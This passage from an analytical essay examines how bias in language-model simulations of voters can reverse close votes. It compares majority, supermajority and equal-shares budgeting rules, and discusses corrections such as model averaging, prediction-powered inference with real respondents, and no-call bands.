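The argument looks even stronger when the loss is averaged over all votes. In the earlier example, where true shares vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, a two-point bias flips about 16 percent of votes. The average flip disappoints only an extra 2 percent of voters, so the average loss is 0.3 percent of voters. Deciding by coin toss would lose about 4 percent, so the biased simulation keeps more than 90 percent of a real majority vote's advantage over a coin toss. Halving the bias would cut the loss to about a quarter, because flips would be rarer and would happen in closer votes.

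The arithmetic is correct, so any reply has to reject one of its assumptions. One assumption is that both sides care equally. Suppose 51 residents want a night bus they would use every day, and 49 would prefer slightly lower taxes. If the bus is worth three times as much to each supporter as the tax cut is to each opponent, the wrong decision loses 3 × 51 − 49 = 104 units of benefit instead of 2. If the opponents care three times as much, the wrong decision is better by 96 units. These cases may balance out over many votes, and a real majority vote also ignores strength of feeling. So unequal intensity does not refute the argument on average, but a single reversal can still do great harm or good, however narrow the margin.

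The argument also assumes that voters want different things. Sometimes they want the same thing but disagree about how to get it, for example about whether a dam would prevent floods. A wrong decision then hurts everyone. If Condorcet's jury theorem applied, reversing even a 51 to 49 majority in a large electorate would almost certainly be a mistake, but real voters are not independent enough for the theorem to apply.

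Finally, under this argument, the majority's only claim to prevail is that its victory pleases more people. In the UK's 2016 referendum, Leave won by 3.8 points. If an official had announced a Remain victory, the share of voters disappointed would have been only 3.8 points higher, but nobody would have accepted that as a defence. People who lose a vote can accept the result because more people voted the other way, and a reversal takes away that reason.

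When a simulation only advises someone who would have decided alone anyway, the majority seems to have no right to get its way, because simulated voters cast no ballots. This argument is less convincing when an organisation defends a decision by saying that most people want it, as an AI developer might under Leike's plan for simulated citizens, because that statement is false if bias has flipped the result.

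### A hundred votes with the same bias

The near-tie argument applies to one vote at a time. Suppose instead that an organisation settles 100 questions by simulated vote, with the same spread of true shares and the same two-point bias. If the model is always biased against option A, say the more conservative one, about 16 outcomes flip, all from A to B.

| How the 100 questions are decided | A wins | B wins | Voters who get their way, on average |
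|---|---|---|---|
| Real majority | 50 | 50 | 54.0% |
| Simulation with a two-point bias against A | 34 | 66 | 53.7% |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50.0% |

The last column shows the near-tie argument again, and it hardly changes. But someone who prefers A every time now wins 34 votes instead of 50, while someone who prefers B every time wins 66. If random errors had caused the 16 flips, about eight would have gone each way and both totals would have stayed at about 50. People who side with A on some questions and B on others would barely notice the bias. So how much a repeated bias matters depends on whether the same people keep losing.

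A constant bias is a strong assumption, because the bias in simulated elections has changed direction from one election to another. It is more plausible when a developer puts a hundred related questions to one model in the same week. The bias also doesn't have to be identical each time. If it averages 2 points against A but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 17 votes flip against A and 3 flip in its favour, so A still gets little more than a third of the wins.

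Nobody would notice this by looking at the votes one by one, because each reversed result was close enough to have gone either way. A total of 66 to 34 might raise suspicion but wouldn't prove bias, because the public may really prefer B more often.

### Rules that do not jump at 50 percent

A small bias has a large effect because majority rule turns a gradually varying vote share into an all-or-nothing result. Other rules place this jump at a different vote share or avoid it. The table shows the effect of a two-point bias against A under three of them.

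| Rule | True share 51%, simulated 49% | True share 55%, simulated 53% | True share 61%, simulated 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A loses instead of winning | no change | no change |
| 60 percent needed to pass | no change | no change | A fails instead of passing |
| 100,000 francs divided by vote share | A's side gets 49,000 instead of 51,000 | 53,000 instead of 55,000 | 59,000 instead of 61,000 |

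A 60 percent supermajority rule moves the point where a small bias can reverse the result from 50 percent to 60. If true shares are spread around 50 percent, a two-point bias against the proposal changes the result about 1.5 percent of the time, because few votes land between 60 and 62 percent. If most proposals have around 60 percent support, the risk is as high as it was for majority rule at 50. It also no longer holds that a wrong close call matters little because voters are almost evenly split. When a proposal with 61 percent support fails by mistake, 61 percent of voters are disappointed instead of 39.

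Proportional allocation changes gradually with the vote share, so a two-point bias always moves two percent of the money. If each of the 100 questions had 100,000 francs attached, majority rule with the biased simulation would give A's side 3.4 million francs in total instead of 5 million, and proportional allocation would give it 4.8 million. But every proportional allocation would be slightly wrong, while majority rule would still get 84 of the 100 exactly right.

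Some yes-or-no questions can be asked as questions of amount. A town deciding whether to lower a speed limit can ask each person for their preferred limit and adopt the median, which has half of the answers on either side. If preferences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, a bias that moves 2 percent of voters from above the median to below it lowers the result by only 0.5 km/h.

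### Dividing a budget with the method of equal shares

Public money usually goes to whole projects, so a city cannot split it by vote share. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones the city should fund. Most cities count these votes with a greedy rule, which funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that still fits the budget, and so on.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and 100,000 francs. Five park projects and five school projects cost 20,000 francs each. Fifty-one voters approve all the park projects and nothing else, and 49 approve all the school projects. The greedy rule funds all five park projects. If a simulation wrongly assigns two park supporters to the schools, the rule funds all five school projects instead.

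The method of equal shares, which is designed to represent voters proportionally, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve:

1. Each voter receives 1,000 francs of virtual money.
2. For every project that its supporters can afford, the method works out the cost per supporter. A park project costs each of its 51 supporters 392 francs, and a school project costs each of its 49 supporters 408.
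3. The method funds the project with the lowest cost per supporter, deducts the payments and repeats. After two park projects, the park supporters have 11,000 francs left, too little for a third. The school supporters then buy two projects and have 9,000 left.
4. The town still has 20,000 francs, and an extra rule decides how to spend it. If the most popular remaining project gets it, that is a third park project.

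The real vote selects three park projects and two school projects, while the biased simulation selects two park projects and three school projects. The bias changes only one of the five projects, whereas the same bias changed all five under the greedy rule.

### Simulated voters under equal shares

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested how well simulated voters reproduce real outcomes under different voting rules, across 363 simulated elections (*Generative AI voting*, *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026). The two Swiss sources are from City Idea, a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in Aarau that used equal shares to choose the actual winners.

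| Source | Options | Real voters simulated | Simulated elections | Agreement of individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | about 17,000 | 21 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey on hypothetical projects | 5 | 3,314 | 207 | 28.0% |
| Actual Aarau vote | 33 | 505 | 135 | 5.7% |

The total of 363 counts each combination of model, profile, ballot format and counting rule as a separate election, but these elections are based on only five real votes or surveys.

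Majumdar and colleagues used six language models for Aarau (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1) and three of these for the American elections. All six are now outdated. A conventional neural network, trained to predict votes from the same personal details, did slightly better than the language models. The Aarau profiles were unusually detailed. Besides age, education and politics, they included which kinds of projects a person favoured and what they wanted from the overall result, such as low costs or proportional representation. Leaving out the project preferences reduced agreement the most, by 18.1 percent.

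The researchers measured agreement by taking every pair of projects in which the real voter preferred one to the other and checking whether the simulated voter had the same preference. They compared outcomes the same way, treating each winning project as preferred to each losing one.

On this measure, the score for pure guessing depends heavily on the ballot format. With two candidates, it is 50 percent. With 33 projects, a simulated voter who picks three at random agrees with a real voter who picked three on about 8.5 percent of pairs. With five projects and two picks each, the figure is 30 percent. The individual votes in both Aarau tests seem to have been little better than guesses.

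The collective results were far better, with agreement between the simulated and real winners averaging 69.9 percent under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, a similar method in which voters earn their virtual money gradually. Majumdar and colleagues report that this was 31.6 percent higher than under the greedy rule, and conclude that fair voting methods are more resilient to simulated voters' errors.

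Part of the difference comes from the number of winners. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that equal shares chose 17 projects in Aarau, ten more than the greedy rule would have. A random set of 17 out of 33 projects agrees with another set of 17 on 26 percent of pairs, compared with 17 percent for sets of seven. To account for this, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the most popular equal-shares winners, as many as the greedy rule selects. The advantage fell to 22.8 percent, and they advise caution with any such comparison.

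They explain the rest by saying that cheap projects need very little support under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84 percent of the winners stayed the same when 80 percent of the voters were left out. A rule this stable will also produce mostly the same winners when many votes are wrong. The real and simulated counts also use the same project prices, which alone make some of the same projects win in both. High agreement on the outcome is therefore better evidence that the rule is stable than that the simulated voters are accurate.

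The researchers also removed the kinds of people who are likely to abstain and let simulated voters stand in for them. When the 126 missing voters were people with little interest in politics, 94 simulated voters recovered up to 50 percent more of the lost agreement than simulated voters did when the missing people were chosen at random. The proportional rules helped less here, recovering about 7 percent more than the greedy rule.

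### Random errors and shared errors

Two studies disagree about which rule is more stable, though they tested different things. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had about 1,800 online participants vote in four invented budget elections with 10 or 20 projects. Under equal shares, counting only 25 to 50 percent of the votes rarely changed the winners, while the greedy results were sensitive to how many people voted. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, took ballots from real city votes and randomly added and removed approvals until the set of winners changed at least half the time. By this test, greedy rules withstood more noise than proportional ones. In one Polish vote, changing 0.24 percent of the approvals usually changed the winners.

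The two tests may differ because Boehmer and colleagues count any change in the winning projects, and a rule with many winners gives one project more chances to replace another. A simulation could therefore pick a wrong small project more often under equal shares, but misdirect more of the budget per error under the greedy rule.

Both tests used random errors, so they provide little evidence about a shared bias. Another result from Fairstein and colleagues is more relevant. They collected votes in six formats, such as approving a fixed number of projects or ranking all of them. A change of format can influence all voters in the same direction, but equal shares funded almost the same projects each time. That is encouraging, but simulated voters are much less consistent than people when the format changes. In the Aarau data, people's choices agreed across formats 97.1 percent of the time, compared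 with 71 to 76 percent for four of the language models.

Majumdar and Pournaras qualified their conclusion in later work led by Yi Qi. They wrote that aggregation absorbs random individual errors, but that systematic errors within a demographic group persist and distort that group's vote share. They based this on simulated presidential votes and did not test budgets, though the same problem could plausibly arise there.

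Suppose 20 of the town's 100 voters want only a skate park that costs 20,000 francs, exactly the virtual money they have between them. If the simulation gets one of the 20 wrong, the other 19 have only 19,000 francs and can't buy it. Under equal shares, the outcome has many small jumps instead of one large one, and a bias against a small group can push that group's project below its threshold. Equal shares can protect a minority only if the votes show what the minority wants. If the simulation gives all 20 the tastes of older residents, their whole share goes to other people's projects.

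### What proportional rules cost

*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* also finds that equal shares often rejects an expensive project that is among the four most popular and funds several cheap ones instead. A 2020 vote in Helenka, Poland, with a budget of $310,000, is an extreme example. A project that cost the whole budget had 403 supporters, and the other 11 voters supported a $6,000 project. Equal shares would fund only the small project, because the 403 supporters' share of the budget is slightly less than the price of the large one. Too little money would then remain for the large project under any rule for spending leftovers.

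*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compares the rules on 35 real votes. Equal shares spread satisfaction more evenly among voters, but it lowered average satisfaction and was harder to explain. People may still prefer it. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) showed participants both outcomes without naming the rules, and they judged the equal-shares result fairer, although voters on average had approved a larger part of the greedy rule's spending.

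A city that wants to keep its voting rule can sometimes fund both tied projects. Boehmer and colleagues suggest testing every result with random noise and using extra money to fund projects that turn out to be effectively tied with a winner.

### Decisions that cannot be divided

None of this helps when the options exclude each other. A country has one president, it either leaves the European Union or stays, and Colombia could not adopt half of its peace agreement. Proportional elections only partly solve the problem. A two-point bias changes only a few seats in a simulated parliament, but if the parties are nearly level, those seats decide which party has the majority and can pass its laws.

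A lottery can make even such decisions proportional on average. If A has 51 percent of the vote, it wins with a probability of 51 percent, and a two-point bias lowers its chance to 49 percent. Over the 100 close questions, A would win about 48 times instead of 50, so the balance between the two sides would barely change. But the lottery would go against the real majority in about 46 of the 100 votes, compared with 16 for the biased simulation, and few people would accept that when choosing a president or deciding on a peace agreement.

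Some questions about how a chatbot should behave allow a compromise. On abortion, it can describe both positions and give each a fair amount of space, or a developer can let users choose between settings. Compromise is harder on whether it should refuse to tell a racist joke. A chatbot that refused 49 percent of such requests at random would match the share of the public that voted for refusal, but it would treat two people who asked for the same thing differently, for no reason that either could accept.

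## Correcting a simulated result or declining to call it

When a simulated result is narrow, a researcher can use past elections, other models or real respondents to try to remove the bias before naming a winner. The researcher can also decline to name a winner when the lead is too small.

### Subtracting the bias seen in past elections

The simplest correction is to measure the bias in an earlier simulation and subtract it from the new result, which works if the bias stays roughly the same. The table shows this correction applied to Qwen3, the main model in Kang's Korean simulations, using the model's error in the previous election. Positive margins mean the Democratic Party led.

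| Election | True margin (points) | Simulated margin | Simulated margin minus the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 parliamentary | +8.3 | −0.9 | −27.7 |
| 2022 presidential | −0.7 | −4.7 | +4.5 |
| 2024 parliamentary | +5.5 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2025 presidential | +8.3 | +22.6 | +31.1 |

The correction gets the 2024 winner right but reverses the correct result of 2022, so the number of correct winners stays at two out of four. It would have worked better within one type of election. Qwen3 leaned towards the conservatives by about nine points of margin in both parliamentary elections, so subtracting the 2020 error from the 2024 result gives a Democratic lead of 6.2 points, very close to the actual margin. But its errors in the three presidential elections varied widely (+27, −4 and +14 points), and in 2024 a forecaster would have had only one earlier parliamentary election to learn from.

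Averaging the bias over several past elections is safer, but the average is itself uncertain. Suppose the bias has a long-run average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher estimates the average from k past elections. Without a correction, the expected squared error is μ² + σ². With the correction it is σ² + σ²/k, so the correction helps only if

|μ| > σ/√k

Qwen3's errors over the five national elections average 3.9 points of margin towards the Democrats, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. With five elections, subtracting the average lean would be likely to help only if it exceeded 7 points. Even with unlimited past elections, the correction would not remove the variation of about 16 points from one election to the next.

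Kang tried a more elaborate correction that weights each simulated voter by model, political orientation and province. If simulated moderates in one province had produced too many Democratic votes in the past, for example, the correction could count them less. Kang fitted the weights to four elections at a time and tested them on the fifth. Compared with a plain average of his four models, the weights reduced the average error in vote shares from 6.1 to 5.8 points, but gave the right winner in three elections instead of four. For 2024, the correction raised the error from 1.3 to 4.8 points and gave the election to the wrong party.

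To check whether the weights reflected a real pattern, Kang shuffled the past election results and refitted the weights, repeating this 100 times. About half of the shuffled versions did as well as the real one on the 2020 election, where the correction had helped most. With so few elections, it is hard to tell a lasting bias from a coincidence. American pollsters have far more elections to learn from, but the direction of their error still reversed in 2026.

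### Combining several models

Averaging models that err in different directions cancels some of the error. For the 2025 presidential election, Kang reports errors of +11.8 points for Qwen3 and −17.2 for EXAONE. Their average, −2.7 points, would still be enough to reverse any vote in which the true winner leads by less than 5.4 points.

However, the first figure is the error in Lee Jae-myung's share and the second comes from his rival's share. The average understates Lee's share of the two-candidate vote by 3.1 points, which was too little to reverse his lead.

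Averaging all four of Kang's models was more accurate than using any one of them. Over the five national elections, the averaged prediction had a mean error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.5 for the best single model and 12.4 for the worst. It had the right winner in four of the five but was wrong about the 2022 presidential election, which was almost tied. It also had the wrong party ahead in that year's local elections, which the conservatives won by 10 points.

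How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If each of K models has a bias with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the bias of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With a σ of 4 points and a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the error to 3.2 points, and averaging more models can't reduce it below 2.8. If the errors were independent, averaging 16 models would reduce it to one point, but developers train their models on much the same internet text, so 16 independent models probably don't exist.

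If all the models err in the same direction, so does their average. Duan and colleagues compared four simulations of the 2024 US election, one using their own decision model, one using GPT-4o mini and two using Jev. All four overstated Kamala Harris's share, by two to six points on average. Any average of the four would therefore overstate it by at least two points, and an error of less than half a point was enough to reverse the result in Wisconsin.

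In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tested the strongest simulated poll they could build for Verasight, with 1,000 simulated Americans and 16 questions. It was off by 6.6 points on average, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model left this error essentially unchanged. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

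Morris and his co-authors conclude that the models share their remaining biases. Some of that shared error may come from the profiles given to the models rather than from the models themselves. Census records don't contain party or past vote, so the researchers had to predict these for each simulated person, and the predictions missed the known totals by about 3.6 points. A second model given the same profiles starts with the same mistakes.

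Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. In Kang's six elections, all four models predicted the same winner only once, in 2017, when the true margin was 17 points. A researcher who required unanimity would have made one correct call and no wrong ones. But models can also err in the same direction, as the four simulations that Duan and colleagues compared show.

### Correcting with real respondents

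Real answers to the same question can correct a bias without any assumption that it resembles past biases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Applied to a simulated vote, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real voters and ask how they would vote.
2. Simulate the same people from their profiles, without showing the model their answers.
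3. Subtract the sample's real share for A from its simulated share. The difference is an estimate of the model's bias.
4. Simulate a much larger number of people whose real votes are unknown.
5. Subtract the estimated bias from A's share in this large simulation.

Suppose the large simulation gives A 49 percent of the vote. In the human sample, 52 percent choose A, but when the model simulates the same people, only 50 percent do. The model has understated A's share by two points, so the corrected share is 51 percent and A wins.

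The method also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the bias. With n real respondents and N other simulated voters, the 95 percent interval extends on either side of the corrected share by

1.96 × √(variance of the individual errors / n + variance of the simulated votes / N)

Simulating a voter takes little compute, so N can be large enough that the second term hardly matters. The interval's width then depends on how many real people answered and how often the model predicts their answers wrongly. The interval is valid however biased the model is, as long as the researcher did not use the same respondents to choose the model or improve the prompt. Otherwise the simulation will look more accurate for those people than it is for everyone else.

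Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this with the more common practice of validating a model on known results and then trusting it on new ones. They argue that such validation can't guarantee that the model will be unbiased in the new case. In one comparison they cite, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant among people. A model that shows differences where people show none could also show a clear majority where voters are evenly split.

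Social scientists have begun to use the method with simulated respondents. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat people's answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, provide software for this in randomised experiments.

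Experiments are easier to correct than close votes because they compare two groups, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out even before the correction. In a close vote, the whole bias shifts the vote share, and the correction has to be accurate to within a point or less.

### How many people the correction requires

A random poll of real people needs about 6,800 respondents to name the right winner of a 51 to 49 vote 95 percent of the time. At that size, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the winner's 51 percent share is 1.645 standard deviations above 50 percent.

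If a simulation gets 85 percent of individual votes right, the same certainty requires about 4,100 people. An individual error is +1 if the model wrongly gives A a vote, −1 if it wrongly takes one away, and zero otherwise. When 15 percent of votes are wrong and the errors nearly cancel, the variance of these errors is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the votes, so the required number of people falls by 40 percent.

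This calculation also shows that if the model gets fewer than 75 percent of votes right, the variance of its errors exceeds 0.25 and the corrected result is less precise than the human sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every simulated vote by a weight. A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero ignores the simulation. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with the right weight it is at least as precise as the human sample alone.

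| Individual accuracy of the simulation | Real respondents needed, weight of one | Real respondents needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| 60% | 10,800 | 6,500 |
| 75% | 6,800 | 5,100 |
| 85% | 4,100 | 3,400 |
| 95% | 1,400 | 1,300 |

The table assumes that the model mispredicts voters on both sides equally often and that the number of simulated voters is practically unlimited. Under these assumptions, the best weight for an accuracy of 85 percent is 0.7.

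The savings depend on accuracy for the people who vote on the question. GPT-3 matched the votes of only 53 percent of independents in 2020, and at that accuracy even the best weight saves less than half a percent of the sample. Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour varies so much.

The required sample also grows as the vote gets closer, quadrupling each time the distance from 50 percent halves. A vote of 50.5 to 49.5 takes about 27,000 people without a simulation, or 16,000 with one that is 85 percent accurate and has a weight of one. A vote of 55 to 45 takes only about 270 people without a simulation, or 160 with the same one, but a simulation is much less likely to get that winner wrong.

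The financial saving is real but limited. Morris and his co-authors put the price of 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. At that price, 6,800 respondents cost about $31,000 and 4,100 cost about $18,000. Kang spent about 25 cents on computing time for a run of 5,000 simulated voters, so nearly all the cost of a corrected simulation comes from interviewing people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulated respondents as an econometric problem, similarly concludes that they can amplify real respondents but not fully replace them.

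### Bias in the human sample

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the people who answer are a random sample of those who vote. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases where the sample and the population differ. If graduates are overrepresented, for instance, the researcher can give them less weight when estimating the model's bias. But weighting cannot correct for differences between people who respond and people with the same profile who don't.

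In the earlier example of a poll whose Republican respondents were less loyal than Republicans in general, a simulation that was exactly right would appear to overstate the Republican share by 1.9 points. The correction would subtract those points and leave the Republican share 1.9 points too low.

If the human sample is as biased as American Senate polls typically are, its result would point to the right winner of a 51 to 49 vote only about 65 percent of the time, even with an unlimited number of respondents.

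Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, address a more severe form of this problem. They collected real Twitter accounts that had mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election and used GPT-3.5 to infer each user's age, education, past vote and intended vote from recent posts. They then estimated how each type of person would vote and weighted the estimates by the number of such people in each state. The weighting corrects for a sample with too many graduates or city dwellers, but whether people post about politics may depend directly on whom they support.

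The bias-correction term adjusts for that dependence. If Biden's supporters are r times as likely to be in the sample as Trump's, the odds of a Biden vote in the sample are r times the true odds, so dividing by r recovers the true odds. If r is 2, an evenly split group appears in the sample as 67 percent for Biden, and the correction returns it to 50 percent. With the correction, the state estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight.

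Correcting a close vote requires a very accurate value of r. If r is really 2.1 and the researcher uses 2, the evenly split group comes out at 51.2 percent for Biden. An error of 5 percent in r is therefore enough to reverse a 51 to 49 vote, in Biden's favour if the value used is too low and against him if it is too high.

The correction also leaves the model's own mistakes in place. Cerina and Duch had human raters classify some of the same accounts. Among those classified as Biden or Trump voters, the raters put 69.4 percent with Biden and GPT-3.5 put 67.9 percent. The raters could also be wrong, but switching between them and GPT-3.5 moved Biden's share by 1.5 points. The method still has an advantage over a purely simulated electorate because it starts from what real people wrote during the campaign.

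### Declaring no winner

A no-call band is a range of simulated margins within which the researcher declares no winner. To set it, the researcher needs the typical error of similar simulations and an acceptable risk of a wrong call at the edge of the band. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a 5 percent risk requires a lead of 1.645 times the root-mean-square error.

Verasight's simulated Senate races in 2026 had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points of margin, so a candidate would need a lead of about 13.7 points, or about 56.8 percent of the simulated vote, before anyone declared a winner. The next table compares the simulations with polling averages for the same races, which had an error of 6.4 points.

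| Accepted risk at the edge of the band | Lead needed in the simulation (points of margin) | Lead needed in the polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.4 |

Such a wide band leaves most contests uncalled. If true vote shares have a standard deviation of 5 points around an even split, a simulation with this error picks the wrong winner in about 22 percent of contests. With a band of 13.7 points, it would call only about 29 percent of them, and about 4 percent of those calls would be wrong. A call at the edge of the band has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong, instead of 5 percent, because close contests are more common than landslides.

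The elections in Kang's study give the band a rough test. Qwen3 showed leads of more than 13.7 points in 2017 and 2025 and had the right winner both times. Applying the band would have avoided Qwen3's wrong calls in 2020 and 2024, but it would also have ruled out the correct call in 2022. It would not have prevented EXAONE's wrong call in 2025, when that model put the losing candidate ahead by 16.8 points.

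The failure is unsurprising, because the 8.3-point estimate comes from one simulation method in 14 American races on a single day. If the typical error is instead 15 points, as it was for Qwen3 in Korea, a call at the edge of a 13.7-point band has an 18 percent risk of being wrong, and keeping that risk to 5 percent would require a lead of almost 25 points.

The error also depends on the question. The simulation by Morris and his co-authors was off by 1.8 points when predicting which party people would support for Congress and by 12.8 points when predicting how much they had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela. If the typical error were 11 points of vote share, which was GPT-6 Sol's smallest error on the eight Korean policy questions, an option would need about 68 percent of the simulated vote to be called the winner. Under that rule, no winner would have been called on the environmental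 question, where the simulated majority was wrong.

A known lean would justify a no-call band that is wider for one party than for the other. If the next simulation leans towards the Republicans as much as Verasight's Senate races did, a Republican needs a simulated lead of about 15.6 points to keep the risk of losing to 5 percent, while a Democrat needs only 4.2. But if the lean reverses, a Democrat who is 4.2 points ahead in the simulation has about a 60 percent chance of losing. A wide band centred on zero seems the better choice until the lean has stayed the same over several elections.

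Adding real respondents can reduce the lead needed to call a simulated vote. With 1,000 respondents and a simulation that is 85 percent accurate, the required lead is about 4 points of margin if the human sample is unbiased, and about 9.5 points if it has the typical bias of Senate polls.

### Who sets the band, and what happens inside it

The width of the band of margins treated as too close to call depends on how much harm a wrong call would do, so the people affected by the decision, or someone accountable to them, should choose the acceptable risk. A company that sells simulations has an interest in a narrow band because customers pay for answers. The width should be set before anyone involved in choosing it sees the result, since someone who knows which side is ahead can choose a width that gives the outcome they want.

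One way to decide how much risk to accept is to compare the cost of a wrong call with the cost of a poll. If a poll costs $30,000 and a wrong decision would cost a town $600,000, the poll is worth buying whenever the chance of a wrong call exceeds 5 percent, assuming the poll would settle the matter. A developer who can't afford a poll for every question about a chatbot's behaviour must accept a higher risk on questions where a mistake does little harm.

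Kang similarly proposes using cheap simulations to find the competitive races and polling only those. This could save a lot of money, but only if the simulations are accurate enough to identify close races. Kang gives the example of a simulated lead of 15 points, which he thinks doesn't need to be accurate to within two. But with Qwen3's typical error of 15 points, the candidate trailing in that simulation would still have about a 16 percent chance of winning.

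If there is no time or money to ask people, someone still has to decide. Keeping the status quo, the obvious default, favors opponents of change. With a band of 13.7 points, a proposal for change would need 56.8 percent of the simulated vote to pass, while its opponents could win with 43.2 percent. This amounts to a supermajority rule, and over many decisions the people who want change would lose more often than they should.

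Following the simulated leader is more even-handed, and on average it does better than a coin toss if the simulation contains any information. It makes most sense for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a three-month trial of a bus route, because officials can correct a mistake once they see how people actually react. When a decision is hard to undo, a real vote will often be worth the wait. If waiting is impossible, officials can decide on the merits and give their reasons, but a simulated lead inside the band does not justify claiming that the majority agrees.
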